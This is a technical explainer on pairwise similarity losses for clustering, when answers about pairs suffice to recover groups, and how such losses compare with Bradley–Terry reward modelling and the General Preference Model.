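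To fix this, they added the network's own predicted answers for unlabelled pairs. These can be right even when the network assigns the images to the wrong groups. In one example, the network classified a sports car as an airliner and a Maltese dog as a football, both with high confidence, but correctly predicted that the two photographs don't belong together. Adding such predictions raised accuracy with 10,000 pairs to 93.2% on CIFAR-10, 57.2% on the 20 classes and 50.7% on the dogs.

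The predicted answers were numbers between 0 and 1, which the loss accepts in place of *y*. Goschenhofer and colleagues found that these worked better than rounding each prediction to "yes" or "no". They calculated each prediction from the distance between the two vectors rather than the inner product, so two identical vectors always counted as a full "yes", however spread out each vector was.

#### Extra terms in the loss

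Zhang and colleagues add two terms that use every item, including those nobody has compared. The first is the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item into a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the item from that list. The loss measures how far the rebuilt item is from the original. If the network gave every item the same list, it couldn't rebuild them, so this term discourages the collapse into one group that "yes" answers alone allow.

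The second is a clustering loss, which moves each item's membership towards a sharper version of itself, computed by squaring each entry, dividing it by the size of its group and rescaling the results to sum to 1. When the groups are equal in size, A's sharper version is (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), the same vector it moves towards when an annotator matches it with its own copy. The clustering loss therefore adds no information about which items belong together, but makes the network assign items more firmly to the groups its features already suggest.

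Adding the clustering loss can help a great deal if the features are good. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 33% to 90% with 600 pairs and from 49% to 97% with 3,000 pairs. On news stories, it lowered accuracy by one or two points. Starting from a pretrained autoencoder also had mixed effects when Zhang and colleagues used 6,000 pairs. It raised accuracy from 88% to 96% on the digits and from 80% to 95% on the news stories, but lowered it from 76% to 74% on photographs of clothing.

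Zhang and colleagues first go through all the items with the reconstruction and clustering losses, then through the answered pairs with the similarity loss, and repeat. They also checked how often adding pairs makes the result worse than using none, a known problem with older methods. Over 100 random sets of 3,600 pairs, this never happened on the digits or the news stories, and it happened 6% of the time on the clothing. With three older methods, it happened 11% to 80% of the time.

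#### The number of groups

The network's last layer has K outputs, one for each group, and K has to be set before training. When the right number is unknown, Hsu and colleagues suggest setting K too high and letting the network leave the spare groups empty. They tested this on photographs in 30 classes, using similarity answers predicted by another network, about 19% of whose "yes" answers were wrong. With K set to 30, training with the loss gave 74.4% accuracy, slightly above the 71.9% for k-means. With K set to 100, it still gave 71.5%, while k-means fell to 34.5%.

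### Comparison with class labels

The first section gave Hsu and colleagues' results for a 16-layer network. They made the same comparison against class labels and the older divergence loss on networks of other depths. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | Class labels | Pairwise similarity loss | Divergence loss |
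|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| VGG11 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 72.2% |
| ResNet18 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 73.8% |
| ResNet50 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 79.6% |
| ResNet101 | 6.5% | 5.6% | 79.9% |

The deepest network did better when trained with the similarity loss than with class labels, even though each "yes" or "no" gives less information than a class name. Hsu and colleagues infer that the loss is less prone to overfitting, since all the ResNets had a training error below 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the similarity loss did slightly worse than class labels, with 36.1% error against 35.4%.

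The divergence loss matched the others in the shallow network, but in the deep ones its error was close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Hsu and colleagues tried a higher learning rate with ten times as much training, which cut the error to 10.4% for VGG11 but only from 81.1% to 76.8% for the 16-layer VGG16. Starting VGG16 from weights trained on 4,000 class labels cut its error to 10.3%. The divergence loss evidently allows a good solution, but training has difficulty reaching it from random weights.

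Hsu and colleagues again took the answers from class labels, so every pair had a correct answer. One pass through the 50,000 training photographs used about 2.5 million pairs. A project that pays people to judge pairs might have 10,000 answers, some of them wrong. The comparison shows that training with this loss can produce good groups, but it doesn't show how many human answers that would take.

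### A logistic function on free embeddings

The network can also give each item an embedding whose numbers may have any sign or size. The inner product of two embeddings can be any real number, so here a logistic function is the right way to turn it into a probability. With *u* for an embedding and *c* for a constant that the network also learns,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(u_i^\top u_j + c\big).$$

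Suppose *c* is −4 and every embedding has a squared length of 8. An item and its copy have identical embeddings, so their inner product is 8 and the probability of "yes" is σ(8 − 4) ≈ 0.98, whichever direction the embeddings point in. Two embeddings at right angles have an inner product of 0, so the probability of "yes" is σ(−4) ≈ 0.02.

This allows for graded similarity. For example, the embeddings for a blue tile and a green tile could be at right angles, with the embedding for a turquoise tile halfway between them. Turquoise would match each of the others with probability 0.84, while blue and green would match each other with probability 0.02. Membership vectors can't represent this, because if blue and green each matched turquoise with probability 0.84, they would have to match each other with probability at least 0.7.

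The code is also simpler, because the standard loss functions that take a logit are stable for extreme values and need no clamping. All-zero embeddings give a zero gradient, as uniform memberships do, but random starting weights avoid that. When the answers are perfectly consistent, the network can keep lowering the loss by making the embeddings longer, so training usually needs a penalty on their length or on the network's weights.

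This method doesn't produce groups, so finding them requires running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings afterwards. The individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning either, because rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change their inner products. Membership vectors have much less freedom, since their entries must be non-negative and sum to 1. Under the right conditions, these constraints are enough to recover the groups.

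### SpherePair

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Angular Constraint Embedding via SpherePair Loss for Constrained Clustering*, also use embeddings but look only at the angle θ between them, so length no longer matters. They calculate the similarity differently for the two answers:

$$s_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{no}} = \frac{1+\cos\big(\min(2\theta,\,180^\circ)\big)}{2}.$$

The loss is −log *s* for a "yes" and −log(1 − *s*) for a "no". It is zero for a "yes" only when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and for a "no" whenever they are at least 90° apart.

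The second formula doubles the angle because three or more groups can't all be opposite each other. Without the doubling, a "no" would have zero loss only at 180°, which is possible for two groups but not for three. Three directions can be at most 120° apart from one another, and ten at most about 96°, but the limit stays above 90° for any number of groups. Doubling the angle moves the point of zero loss to 90°. Zhang and Chen prove that every answer can then be satisfied at once, provided the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are groups.

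With two formulas, the loss no longer comes from a probability model. At 60°, *s* is 0.75 for a "yes" and 0.25 for a "no", so the "probabilities" of the two answers would be 0.75 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which add up to 1.5. Zhang and Chen don't need probabilities, because they use the trained embeddings only as input to k-means. Anyone who wants to know how likely two items are to match would need to estimate that separately.

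The network can be trained without specifying the number of groups, which can be estimated afterwards from how many dimensions the embeddings actually use. With 20 true classes, the estimates ranged from 18 to 22. On a news collection with ten classes of very unequal size, the method found only the six largest.

Zhang and Chen compared SpherePair with the inner-product loss on eight data sets of images and text. When both started from random weights, SpherePair's test accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher with 1,000 pairs. With 10,000 pairs the advantage shrank to between 0 and 6 points. On CIFAR-10, SpherePair scored 84.2% against 70.1% with 1,000 pairs, and 90.0% against 89.5% with 10,000. Part of the advantage with 1,000 pairs may come from SpherePair's reconstruction loss on all the training items rather than from its use of angles, since the inner-product network learned only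 from the pairs.

SpherePair also worked better with unbalanced answers. Zhang and Chen took 10,000 balanced pairs and added as many as 90,000 more, mostly from a few groups. The inner-product loss then did worse on most data sets, while SpherePair stayed stable. That could matter in practice, since the pairs people happen to have compared are rarely spread evenly. However, these answers also came from class labels, and Zhang and Chen list wrong answers among the problems SpherePair doesn't yet handle.

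## When the answers are enough to recover the groups

Training with the pairwise similarity loss can only recover the inner product of each pair's membership vectors, and very different sets of vectors can have the same inner products. If two such sets put the items into different groups, we can't tell which set is right by collecting more answers about the same items.

### Same inner products, different groups

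Suppose two items have the membership vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Their inner product is 0.37, and group 1 is the most likely group for both. The vectors (0.167, 0.367, 0.467) and (0.167, 0.467, 0.367) also have an inner product of 0.37, but their most likely groups are 3 and 2. A network could fit the answers equally well with either pair, even though only the first pair puts the two items in the same group.

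Membership vectors for three groups correspond to points in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents full membership of one group, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If you draw an arrow from the centre to each item, the inner product of two membership vectors is 1/3 plus the inner product of their arrows. That depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them, so turning all the arrows together around the centre changes no inner product, and neither does flipping the whole picture over. This is the rotation ambiguity. The second pair of vectors above is the first pair after a half-turn, which replaces each entry *x* with 2/3 − *x*. (Bradley–Terry scores have a simpler ambiguity, since adding the same number to all of them changes no prediction.)

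Memberships can't be negative, so a rotation is possible only if every item stays inside the triangle. A half-turn works whenever no membership is above 2/3. Photograph A from earlier, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), rules it out because 0.7 would become about −0.03. But non-negativity doesn't always remove the rotation ambiguity, although *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) states that it does. Gillis and Luce (2024) note in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* that it is typically not enough.

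With two groups, this problem doesn't arise. The triangle becomes a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the only way to move the segment onto itself is to swap its ends, which just renames the groups. Two membership vectors (0.5 + *d*, 0.5 − *d*) and (0.5 + *e*, 0.5 − *e*) have inner product 0.5 + 2*de*. One pair isn't enough to find *d* and *e*, because 0.3 and 0.2 give the same inner product, 0.62, as 0.4 and 0.15. The three inner products among three items are enough to find their memberships, up to swapping the groups, provided no item is split evenly between them. With three or more groups, recovery depends on where the items lie.

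### Recovering the probabilities

In their theory, Nguyen and colleagues add two assumptions to their model of random answers. The first is that an unknown function turns each item's features, such as the pixels of a photograph, into its true membership vector. The second is that M pairs are drawn at random from N items, with every pair equally likely. A separate theorem covers annotators who confuse one group with another.

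The proof first shows that training recovers the N × N table of "yes" probabilities. The average log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If the true probability is 0.37, the average loss is 0.659 for a prediction of 0.37 and 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5. So if a network's average loss is close to the minimum, most of its predicted probabilities must be close to the true ones.

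The network can miss that minimum for two reasons. First, it is trained on only M answers, so the loss it minimises differs from the average over all possible answers. This gap grows with the complexity of the network and shrinks roughly as 1/√M. Second, the network may be unable to represent the true function exactly. Nguyen and colleagues add bounds on these two errors to bound the mean squared error of the whole table.

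Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a generalised form of 1-bit matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table of numbers from yes/no observations of some of its entries. Work on that problem usually assumes that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that a single network of limited complexity computes every membership vector, so an answer about one photograph also gives information about others that look like it.

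The two problems also have different targets. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012), a logistic or similar function turns each entry into the probability of a "yes", and the aim is to recover the entries, which are logits in the logistic case. The error bound contains a factor that equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) at the most extreme probability *p* allowed, which is about 100 when *p* is 0.99 and about 1,000 when *p* is 0.999. The factor reflects the difficulty of telling extreme logits apart, since those two probabilities have very different logits but produce almost the same answers. *Probabilistic low-rank matrix completion on finite alphabets* (2014) proves faster convergence under milder assumptions about which entries are observed. The similarity model has no logistic function between the table and the answers, a form that *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion*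 (2023) calls binary matrix factorization. It requires only the probabilities, so it avoids the difficulty with extreme logits.

### Anchor items

The rotation ambiguity remains even if we know the table of probabilities. The simplest way to remove it is to have at least one anchor item for each group, an item that belongs wholly to that group.

An anchor item's inner product with itself is 1, so any set of vectors that fits the table must place it wholly in one group. Two anchor items from different groups have an inner product of 0, so the vectors must place them in different groups. Every other item's inner product with the anchor for group *k* is therefore its membership in group *k*. Photograph A, for example, has inner products of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the three anchors. This holds even if we don't know beforehand which items are the anchors, and only the numbering of the groups remains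 undetermined.

When every item belongs wholly to one group, every item is an anchor, and the condition holds as long as no group is empty. The condition matters when the collection contains mixtures, and adding a few unmistakable examples of each group would help meet it.

### The sufficiently scattered condition

Anchor items aren't always necessary, but recovery is impossible if all the items lie inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle, because you can rotate them by any angle and they will stay inside the triangle. This circle touches each side at its midpoint and contains every membership vector whose inner product with itself is at most 1/2.

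Items are sufficiently scattered when they surround the circle. Imagine stretching a rubber band around all the points. The whole circle must lie inside the band, and a second requirement excludes borderline cases in which some other rotation still fits. For K groups, a higher-dimensional shape replaces the triangle, and the circle becomes a ball containing the membership vectors *m* that satisfy

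$$\|m\|^2 \le \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

We can see why this is enough by keeping the items still and rotating the triangle. The rotated triangle has the same inscribed circle, but its sides touch the circle at different points. The rubber band lies outside the circle everywhere except at the original three midpoints, so a rotated side would cut through the band and leave at least one item outside the triangle.

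For example, suppose six items have the vector (0.7, 0.3, 0) and its rearrangements. None is an anchor, but they surround the circle, so their inner products determine their groups up to renumbering. If the vectors are instead (0.6, 0.4, 0) and its rearrangements, the half-turn changes the first to (0.067, 0.267, 0.667) and keeps all six inside the triangle, so the same inner products also fit a different set of groups. The borderline case is (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the six points form a regular hexagon that the half-turn maps onto itself.

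Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014) proved in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited* that this kind of scattering makes the vectors unique when their inner products are known exactly. Nguyen and colleagues combine that result with their own to show that, as the number of answers grows without limit, the error in the table goes to zero, so the learned vectors must match the true ones up to a relabelling of the groups.

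#### How demanding the condition is

The circle touches every side of the triangle, so the rubber band has to reach every side too. This means that, for each group, some items must have a membership of exactly zero. Gillis and Luce give the minimum number of such items per group as K − 1, where K is the number of groups, so with ten groups the minimum is nine.

Having the minimum number doesn't guarantee success. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls the condition fairly mild, citing simulations in which random vectors with K − 1 zeros per group almost always met it. That looks too optimistic when there are few groups. With three groups, the two items on each edge of the triangle must lie on opposite sides of that edge's midpoint. If their positions are random, this happens half the time for one edge and one time in eight for all three.

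Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gillis and Luce checked it exactly with commercial optimisation software, which took 6.3 seconds or less on average for up to ten groups and ten times as many items as groups. Many random sets failed when there were only five times as many items as groups, even when each item belonged to few groups. More passed when there were ten times as many.

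Two assumptions in the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues also conflict. The theorem assumes that the true memberships are sufficiently scattered and that a network with a softmax output can represent them exactly. But softmax never outputs an exact zero, and memberships without zeros can't be sufficiently scattered. Real networks can therefore only approximate the theorem's conditions, though a close approximation can be good enough. For example, if the six items are (0.69, 0.3, 0.01) and its rearrangements, they can rotate by about 2.6° in either direction and stay inside the triangle. Such a rotation changes no membership by more than 0.02.

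### Items the network has never seen

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the network's average error on new items from the same source is at most its error on the training items plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/√N. The same renumbering of the groups applies to training and new items, so the group names need to be checked only once.

### Testing the guarantee with real numbers

The theorem for sufficiently scattered items assumes unlimited answers. With anchor items, Nguyen and colleagues also give a bound for a finite number M. Its main term is

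$$\frac{4N}{K}\,\epsilon^2,$$

where ε² is the bound on the mean squared error of the table. They say the result starts to make sense when N is below the order of K√M. With K = 10 and M = 10,000, that is about 1,000 items, but their experiments used 10,000. By the same rule, 10,000 items would need about a million answers.

Even that rule allows too many items. The theorem bounds an error averaged over items and groups, which can never exceed 2/K, or 0.2 for ten groups. A bound above 0.2 is therefore uninformative, and requiring a lower one reduces the limit on the number of items to the order of √M, or about 100.

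The theorem's other conditions are even stricter. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ − K²/M^(1/4), where δ is a small chance of failure that the user chooses. With the paper's numbers, K²/M^(1/4) is 10, so the guaranteed probability is negative. It can become positive only with more than 100 million answers. M^(1/4) must also be at least 8K², which for ten groups means over 400 billion answers.

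The factor N comes from a worst case in the proof. The proof finds each item's memberships from its comparisons with the K anchor items, which fill only a small part of the table, and it allows for all the table's error to fall on those entries. If the error were spread evenly, this term would not have the factor N. Nguyen and colleagues call the bound pessimistic and say that far fewer answers can work. With 10,000 error-free answers, the plain loss grouped 92–97% of their training photographs correctly, compared with 71–85% for k-means, which used the same pretrained features but no answers.

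The bound also weakens as memberships approach certainty, even though you would expect clear-cut groups to be the easiest to recover in practice. To keep the loss finite, Nguyen and colleagues assume that every network they consider gives each pair a probability between α and 1 − α, and one of the main terms in ε² is proportional to 1/α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes that term 100 times larger.

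Anchor items make this worse, because two anchors from different groups have a true probability of exactly zero, which is below any positive α. The network can't match this probability, and the term in ε² for the mismatch always exceeds 5. The mean squared error of a table of probabilities can't exceed 1, so with exact anchors the finite bound is uninformative however many answers there are. A more careful proof could probably fix this, since predicting 0.001 for a pair with a true probability of zero adds very little to the expected loss.

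The theory explains why the similarity loss can recover groups without the extra terms that Zhang and colleagues added, and why it may fail on a collection made up entirely of mixtures. It doesn't specify how many answers are needed. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, that K is correct and that the pairs are random. Active selection deliberately violates the last assumption. A project would need experiments to find out whether it meets these assumptions closely enough.

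### Guarantees from network analysis

Researchers who study social networks have worked on nearly the same problem. In the mixed-membership stochastic block model, each person belongs partly to several communities, and two people are linked with probability

$$P_{ij} = \rho\, m_i^\top B\, m_j.$$

The matrix *B* sets how readily members of each pair of communities form links, and ρ sets the overall density of links. The similarity model is the special case in which *B* is the identity matrix and ρ is 1.

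*Estimating Mixed Memberships with Sharp Eigenvector Deviations* (Mao, Sarkar and Chakrabarti, 2017) proves that one anchor item per community is enough to identify the memberships if *B* has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. It also proves that anchors are necessary if every link probability between communities is strictly between 0 and 1. The second result doesn't apply to the similarity model, because its *B* contains only zeros and ones, so scattered items can replace anchors.

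Anchors are a strong requirement in this field too. Researchers often assume that memberships follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over vectors that sum to 1, and *Provable Overlapping Community Detection in Weighted Graphs* (2020) points out that the chance of drawing even one exact anchor from it is zero. Mao and colleagues add one anchor per community to the random draws. Huang and Fu (2019), in *Detecting Overlapping and Correlated Communities without Pure Nodes*, avoid anchors by solving an optimisation problem based on convex geometry, and prove that its solution gives the true memberships if those memberships are sufficiently scattered. Newer theory still uses anchors. *Identifiability and Spectral Estimation of Mixed Memberships in Heterogeneous Multilayer Networks* (2026) guarantees finding one for each community, provided the mixed items are far enough from the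 corners compared with the estimation error.

The results of Mao and colleagues also suggest that the number of answers needn't grow as fast as N². Suppose a project asks about each pair with probability ρ, and counts a pair as linked only if it asked about the pair and got a "yes". The links then follow the block model exactly, with the similarity model's *B* and density ρ. Mao and colleagues prove that every item's estimated membership vector converges to the true one if the number of pairs asked about per item grows somewhat faster than the square of log N, so the total number of answers need only grow a little faster than N. But the constants make this condition impractical. For ten groups and 10,000 items, it would require over half a million answered pairs per item, when each item has only 9,999 possible partners.

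Choosing the pairs deliberately may reduce the number of answers needed. *Mixed Membership Graph Clustering via Systematic Edge Query* (2020) gives a method that asks about a systematic pattern of pairs instead of random ones, with a guarantee for recovering mixed memberships. The method uses only the links, so it can't fill gaps using the items' appearance, as a trained network can.

### Allowing for error without anchors

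Probabilities estimated from finitely many answers always contain some error. When the items only just surround the circle, even small errors could make the half-turn possible again. Vectors such as (0.7, 0.3, 0) exceed the two-thirds limit by only 0.033, so errors of about that size could be enough.

In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) analyse this for the related problem of finding the smallest triangle-like shape that encloses noisy data points. They replace the inscribed circle with a larger one, keep only the part inside the triangle, and require the items to surround that part. At one extreme this is the ordinary condition, and at the other it requires an anchor in every corner. The amount of noise their guarantee allows falls to zero as the requirement approaches the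 ordinary condition. When the items satisfy the stricter condition comfortably, the error grows at most as the square root of the noise, and near the anchor extreme it grows in proportion to the noise.

*Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) gives a finite-sample error analysis without anchors for models that find topics in documents. Neither result covers yes/no answers about pairs. Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of a finite-sample analysis for sufficiently scattered items as a limitation of their work.

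## How the loss compares with Bradley–Terry reward modelling

The pairwise similarity loss and the Bradley–Terry loss are both log losses on a question with two possible answers. Swapping the two items leaves the answer unchanged for the similarity loss (whether A belongs with B) but reverses it for Bradley–Terry (whether A is better than B). Most of the other differences follow from this one.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry loss

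In the original model, an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e to the power of a score *r*, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength, gives the logistic function:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

In a reward model, the items are replies to a prompt, and a network computes their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model processes the prompt and reply and converts its internal state, often at the last token, into a single number. The negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice is the loss from the first section.

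Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from assumptions about annotators. They assume that each reply has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever reply looks better. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, and the share of annotators who prefer the first reply is σ of the difference in true values. Normally distributed biases give the Thurstone model instead, which replaces σ with a slightly different curve. All the randomness in this derivation comes from differences between annotators, whereas in Hsu and colleagues' model of similarity judgements annotators never err and only the network is uncertain.

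The gradient is simpler than that of the similarity loss. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-p.$$

When two replies score 3 and 1 and the annotator prefers the higher-scoring one, *p* is 0.88. The gradient for each score then has size 0.12, so training pushes the scores apart only slightly. If the annotator prefers the other reply, the gradient has size 0.88 and training pushes the scores together. As with the similarity loss, no answer can contribute more than 1 to any entry of the gradient.

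The two losses behave differently at the start of training. With Bradley–Terry, when all the scores are equal, *p* is 0.5 and each comparison gives a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on each of the two scores. The similarity loss has zero gradient when all the memberships are uniform, because the groups are interchangeable. Bradley–Terry training has no such point, because "higher" and "lower" are not interchangeable.

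### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. To make the scores unique, statisticians usually require them to sum to zero or set one reference item's score to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) compares these two conventions.

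The scores have more free constants if the comparisons don't link all the items. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction about the observed pairs, though it could move A from below C to above it. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical condition. The data can determine the scores, up to a single constant, if and only if a chain of compared pairs connects every two items.

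Even then, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. If item A has won every comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite scores exist only if, however you divide the items into two sets, each set has at least one win against the other.

The disconnected case has a counterpart in the similarity loss. If annotators never compare photographs from one set with photographs from another, and each photograph has its own free membership vector, the groups can be numbered differently in each set, so group 1 in the first set might be group 3 in the second.

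A reward-modelling data set with N replies often has only N/2 comparisons, so each reply appears once and no two comparisons share a reply. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking that covered 130 language models with 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. If every reply had its own free score, each pair would have its own free constant, and the gap between the winner's score and the loser's would grow without limit. Reward models work because a single network scores all the replies, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar replies, as with the similarity loss.

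Sun and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the network's score differences converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Their bound contains the factor 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which also appears in the bound for 1-bit matrix completion and is very large when one reply almost always wins. They conclude that annotators should compare replies of fairly similar quality. As noted earlier, the similarity loss avoids this problem.

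#### One free constant per prompt

Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all replies to a prompt does not change the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This often does no harm, because the highest-scoring reply to a prompt is the same whatever the constant is. Some reinforcement learning methods also subtract the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

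Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on this freedom. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the method expresses a reply's reward in terms of how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating that term would mean summing over every possible reply, but this is unnecessary because both replies in a comparison share the term, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry probability.

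The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models on 1,512 replies to 378 prompts. People had rated each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Replies selected by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated replies to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33.

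The largest fall was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Its constants were therefore far from arbitrary, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine them. The network had presumably learned what good replies have in common across prompts. Training can also target the constant directly. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of a model to match both each prompt's average rating and the differences within the prompt, and another to match only the differences. The second version ranked replies within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the replies it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 lower.

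### The two losses side by side

Minimising either loss is maximum likelihood estimation for a yes/no outcome. The losses differ only in the formula for *p*, which is the probability of "yes" for similarity judgements and the probability that the first reply is better for Bradley–Terry.

| | Pairwise similarity loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Do these two belong together? | Which of these two is better? |
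| Effect of swapping the items | None | *p* becomes 1 − *p* |
| Quantity learned for each item | Membership vector | Score |
| Link to probability | The inner product is the probability | Logistic function of the score difference |
| Ambiguity left | Numbering of the groups, and possibly a rotation if the items aren't sufficiently scattered | A constant for each connected set of items, such as the replies to one prompt |
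| Free numbers per item | K − 1 | 1 |

A probability of 0.5 also means different things in the two models. In the Bradley–Terry model, it means that two replies have equal scores. The replies need not be alike, since a good recipe and a good limerick could score the same. In the similarity model, 0.5 can come from doubt about the groups or from items that belong to several groups.

With two groups, both models use one free number per item, so their symmetries are easy to compare. If two items have memberships of 0.5 + *d* and 0.5 + *e* in group 1, the probability of a "yes" is 0.5 + 2*de*. With *d* and *e* as scores, the Bradley–Terry probability that the first item is preferred is σ(*d* − *e*). Swapping the items leaves *de* unchanged but changes the sign of *d* − *e*. Changing the sign of every item's number also leaves all the products unchanged, but it reverses every preference.

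### Splitting a score into two parts

The same distinction applies to embeddings of any length. A bilinear score multiplies each entry of one embedding by each entry of the other, gives each product a weight, and adds everything up. With the weights in a matrix *M*, the score for embeddings *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀ*Mv*, and an ordinary inner product is the special case in which *M* is the identity matrix. Any square matrix splits into two parts:

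$$M = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(M+M^\top)}_{\text{symmetric}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(M-M^\top)}_{\text{skew-symmetric}}.$$

Swapping *u* and *v* leaves the symmetric part of the score unchanged and reverses the sign of the skew-symmetric part. For example, take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u=(1,2), \quad v=(3,1).$$

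The score is 16 in one order and 26 in the other, because the symmetric part contributes 21 in both orders while the skew-symmetric part contributes −5 in the first and +5 in the second.

A model of similarity can use only the symmetric part, because the probability of "yes" must be the same in both orders. In a model of preference, the probabilities of "A is better" and "B is better" must sum to 1, so the log-odds must change sign when the items are swapped, and only the skew-symmetric part does this.

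If the log-odds of a preference model also contain a symmetric part, the model has a position bias. In the example, a model with log-odds of 16 in one order and 26 in the other would predict a win for whichever reply comes first. Some preference models read both replies in a single text, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that these models' predictions depend on the order of the replies. Developers shuffle the replies during training to reduce the effect, but it doesn't disappear.

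### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid the position bias with their General Preference Model, which applies a logistic function to a purely skew-symmetric score. In the simplest version, each reply has an embedding with two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the log-odds that reply *i* beats reply *j* are

$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

If every reply's embedding is (*r*, 1), this becomes *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Letting the second number vary allows the model to represent preferences that a single score per reply cannot.

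Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of the three choices are differences between scores, and they always sum to zero around the loop:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

The three score differences can't all be positive, so at least one prediction must be wrong or a tie. If each choice appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three replies the same score, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison.

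In the General Preference Model, we can place the three replies A, B and C on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 120° and 240°. The score *s* is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first reply to the second. It is sin 120° = 0.87 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. Each preferred reply wins with probability σ(0.87) = 0.70, and the loss is 0.35. Embeddings of length 1 can't produce a score above 1 here, so Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 during training. This raises the probability in the example to 0.9998.

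The full model has several such pairs of numbers. The network computes a weight for each pair from the prompt, so different qualities can matter for different prompts. With enough pairs, the model can represent any table of preferences whose log-odds change sign when the two replies are swapped. The network still processes each reply only once, whereas a model that takes two replies together as input must run separately for every pair of replies.

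#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles using four data sets of 216 to 363 items, which they built from existing ratings of replies. They created each cycle by switching criteria. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices in all four sets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

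A single score ranks the three replies in a cycle, so it can get at most two of the three choices right. Its ceiling on complete cycles is therefore 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley–Terry results were close to that, though Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing. The test choices also came from the same data sets as the training choices. The experiment shows that their model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences form them.

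They also tested both models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies. Accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley–Terry to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The higher figures are for the best of four embedding sizes, but even the smallest size scored 80.3% and 91.4%. RewardBench tests one choice at a time and contains no cycles, so these gains aren't direct evidence of cyclic preferences.

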